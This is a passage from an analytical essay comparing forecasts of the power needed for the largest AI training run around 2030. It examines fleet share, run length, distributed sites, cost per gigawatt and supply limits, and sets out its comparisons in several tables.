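The choice of month is a convention, but the choice of starting power depends on whether Grok 3 was typical of record-setting runs or ahead of the trend. At growth of 2.6 times a year, a start of 80 MW leads to about 490 MW in November 2026, and a start of 150 MW leads to about 920 MW. Informal estimates for the largest models of 2026 imply a cluster of only about 300 MW, which favors the lower start.

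### The share of a fleet that one run gets

*AI 2027* puts its leading company's whole fleet at 10 GW in December 2027 and its Agent-2 run at 1.3 GW. The run ends in March 2027, when the fleet draws 3.7 GW. Fleet growth from March to December accounts for a factor of 2.7 in the gap between the two figures, and the run's use of only part of the fleet accounts for a factor of 2.8.

By 2030 a leading company might have 30 GW, roughly what 22V Research expects of Anthropic by the end of the decade. The shares that appear in the forecasts and in OpenAI's accounts lead to very different runs:

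| Share of the fleet | Source of the share | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | OpenAI's final runs in 2024, as a share of its cloud bill | 2 GW |
| 20 percent | Dean, for late 2027 | 6 GW |
| 40 percent | Dean, for 2024 to 2026 | 12 GW |
| 50 percent | Anthropic, if serving users takes as much power as training | 15 GW |
| 80 percent | Epoch AI, August 2024 | 24 GW |

The 7 percent is an average over a year, so it understates the share of the fleet that a shorter run occupies while it lasts. A single 100-day run using all that computation would take 26 percent of the fleet, or nearly 8 GW, and a 200-day run would take about 4 GW. OpenAI releases several models a year, so the largest run would probably get only part of that computation.

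Part of the disagreement is about what counts as training. A press report cited by EPRI projected that OpenAI would spend $6 billion on computing in 2024, including $3 billion on training models. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for about a sixth of that $3 billion. In 2022, Facebook researchers reported that training took 20 percent of the company's AI power capacity, experiments 10 percent and running finished models 70 percent. Facebook used AI mostly for recommendations at the time, so its split is a poor guide to that of a company that develops frontier models.

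### Run length

A run that takes twice as long needs half the power for the same computation. Epoch AI's 2e29 FLOP run needs 13 GW if it lasts 100 days and 6.5 GW if it lasts 200. EPRI's median forecast of 9.5 GW in early 2030 assumes that runs will have lengthened to about 200 days, and at 100 days it would be 19 GW. Aschenbrenner's cluster could be half as large if it ran for 200 days.

It is hard to tell whether developers now prefer shorter runs, because EPRI's examples end in early 2025. Frequent releases don't prove that runs are short, since a company can release several models from one long pre-training run by post-training each differently.

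In its comparison of Rubin with Blackwell, Nvidia assumes that a model with 10 trillion parameters is trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Finishing Epoch AI's run in 30 days would take 43 GW. Nvidia profits from large clusters, so its example is weak evidence of what developers do. In Dean's scenario, the largest run lasts almost a year. Epoch AI's data on past runs also support assuming longer runs, at least up to 2025.

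### One site or many

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW run that uses the spare capacity of 23 existing gas power plants. Developers would build a data center near each plant and connect them with a 4,800 km fiber network. The average site would need about 435 MW, and several existing data centers already have more than that.

If developers split a 10 GW training run across distant sites in 2030, EPRI's forecast of 4 to 16 GW for the largest run would be right, but RAND's figure of up to 8 GW for the largest site would be about 18 times too high. The run would use the same computation and power as it would at a single site, unless chips sat idle while data moved between sites. If that reduced utilization from 35 to 30 percent, the run would need 17 percent more power or more time.

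Networking equipment is unlikely to keep developers from using a single site. According to Chu and colleagues, the largest number of chips that a network can connect is

**2 × (ports per switch / 2)^layers of switches**

Three layers of Nvidia's 144-port switches can connect 746,496 Rubin chips in one network, and those chips need 1.9 to 2.9 GW. Three layers of 512-port switches can connect 33.5 million chips, which is more than any of these forecasts requires and far more than one site will be able to power.

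The evidence for training over long distances is weaker. Google has trained Gemini across multiple sites, and Microsoft has linked distant sites. Other projects train models on computers around the world, but EPRI describes these projects as much smaller than frontier runs.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning may use different infrastructure from pre-training, which EPRI suggests could make distributed training easier. Dean expects post-training to grow from 40 percent of the leading company's training computation in 2024 to 95 percent in late 2027.

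### The price of a gigawatt

Situational Awareness needs gigawatts to become much cheaper, and so far they haven't.

| Source | Cost per GW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, for 2030 | $10 billion | $1 trillion for 100 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, for 2030 | $22 billion | $200 billion of hardware for 9 GW, without buildings |
| Dean, for 2027 | $27 billion | $15,000 and 550 watts per H100e |
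| EPRI, for 2025 | $37 billion | $371 billion for about 10 GW |
| Epoch AI, typical data center | $44 billion | Per gigawatt of server power |
| Foxconn, June 2026 | up to $47 billion | Rubin data center |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | $50 billion | Data center with chips |

Epoch AI's figure falls to about $34 billion to $40 billion when measured by facility power, with the usual allowance for cooling. It may also be out of date, because Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* bases its server count on an older Blackwell system. Morgan Stanley estimates that the newer Rubin rack costs large cloud companies $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. Memory makes up about a quarter of the Rubin rack's price.

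Chu and colleagues estimated in February that Rubin's capital cost per chip was only about 45 percent above the GB300's. A Rubin chip also draws 29 to 64 percent more power than a GB300. Depending on which estimates are right, Rubin capacity costs between 12 percent less and 52 percent more per watt than GB300 capacity.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by the brokerage Bernstein in which power equipment (generators and turbines, transformers, and backup power supplies) makes up about 15 percent of the cost. A lower price per gigawatt would therefore have to come mostly from cheaper chips.

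At Foxconn's price, Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion would buy 21 GW, or about 5.4 million Rubin chips. Their rated speed at 8-bit precision would be 9.5e22 FLOP per second, 95 percent of what he expected the money to buy in 2030. At 16-bit precision, it would be only 22 percent of what he expected. So if developers train in 8-bit, his forecasts of cost and computing speed are consistent with each other even at 2026 prices, but his power forecast of 100 GW is not consistent with them.

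### Limits on chips, power and money

A shortage can lower the result in only a few of the forecasts. In this table, "model" means a limit can lower the forecast, and "check" means the forecasters compared their result with supply, or discussed the limit, without changing the number.

| Forecast | Chips | Power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | check | check | check |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | model | model | no |
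| RAND, world total | model | no | no |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | check | check | check |
| Dean | model | no | check |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | no | check | no |
| EPRI, largest run | no | check | check |
| Ontiveros and colleagues, US data centers | model | check | check |

Ontiveros and colleagues model the grid in detail, using data on 40,000 power generation assets. They expect on-site generators to supply the power that the grid can't, so the grid shortage doesn't lower their forecast of data center construction.

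Only Epoch AI lowers its estimate to account for limited power. In its median case, one developer could get enough chips for a run of about 43 GW but only 8 GW of electricity. That power limit now looks too strict, because the study allowed 30 GW for all AI in the United States in 2030, and the country already had roughly 22 GW for AI at the end of 2025.

None of the forecasts includes a model of financing that could lower its estimate, though money may become scarce before 2030. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than their businesses bring in have to borrow, sell shares or use their reserves.

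The forecasts that extrapolate training computation also depend on leading developers continuing to grow faster than the rest of the industry. Josh You of Epoch AI illustrates this with a case where OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the total, which would give them about 80 percent within five years. After that, fourfold annual growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year. Starting from his figure of $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass the $8 trillion in Aschenbrenner's table for 2030. Josh You thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

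### Disputes and conventions

The table ranks the assumptions by how much they can change a forecast of the largest run in 2030, with everything else held constant.

| Assumption | Range | Factor | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, including 8-bit arithmetic | No gain, or 33 to 52 percent a year from 2024 | 5.5 to 12 | Dispute |
| Share of a fleet in one run | 7 to 80 percent | 11 | Mostly dispute |
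| Limit on supply | Chips only, or power too | 5 | Dispute |
| Price per gigawatt, for $1 trillion | $10 billion or $47 billion | 4.7 | Dispute |
| Growth of computation, 2025 to 2030 | 3.6 or 4.9 times a year | 4.7 | Dispute |
| Date within 2030 | Start or end | 2.6 | Convention |
| Run length | 100 or 200 days | 2 | Dispute |
| EPRI's starting power | 80 or 150 MW | 1.9 | Partly convention |
| Power of an H100 | 1,000 to 1,700 watts | 1.7 | Mostly convention |
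| Power counted | IT equipment or whole facility | 1.1 to 1.3 | Convention |
| Number of sites | 1 or 23 | about 1 for the run, 23 for the largest site | Convention, if the forecast is for a run |

The factors can't all be multiplied together. The price per gigawatt and the supply of power, for example, both limit the same cluster, and a company that reaches one limit may never reach the other. Some of the assumptions also work against each other. Cheaper computation could lead developers to train larger models, and a company that can't get enough power might run its chips for longer.

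Two forecasters who expect the same chips, budgets and training runs could still publish figures more than four times apart if they choose different months of 2030 and different values for the power of an H100.

Published chip specifications and prices can narrow the disputes about efficiency and cost each year. The share of a company's chips used for one training run is harder to estimate, because companies rarely disclose it and can change it within months without building anything.
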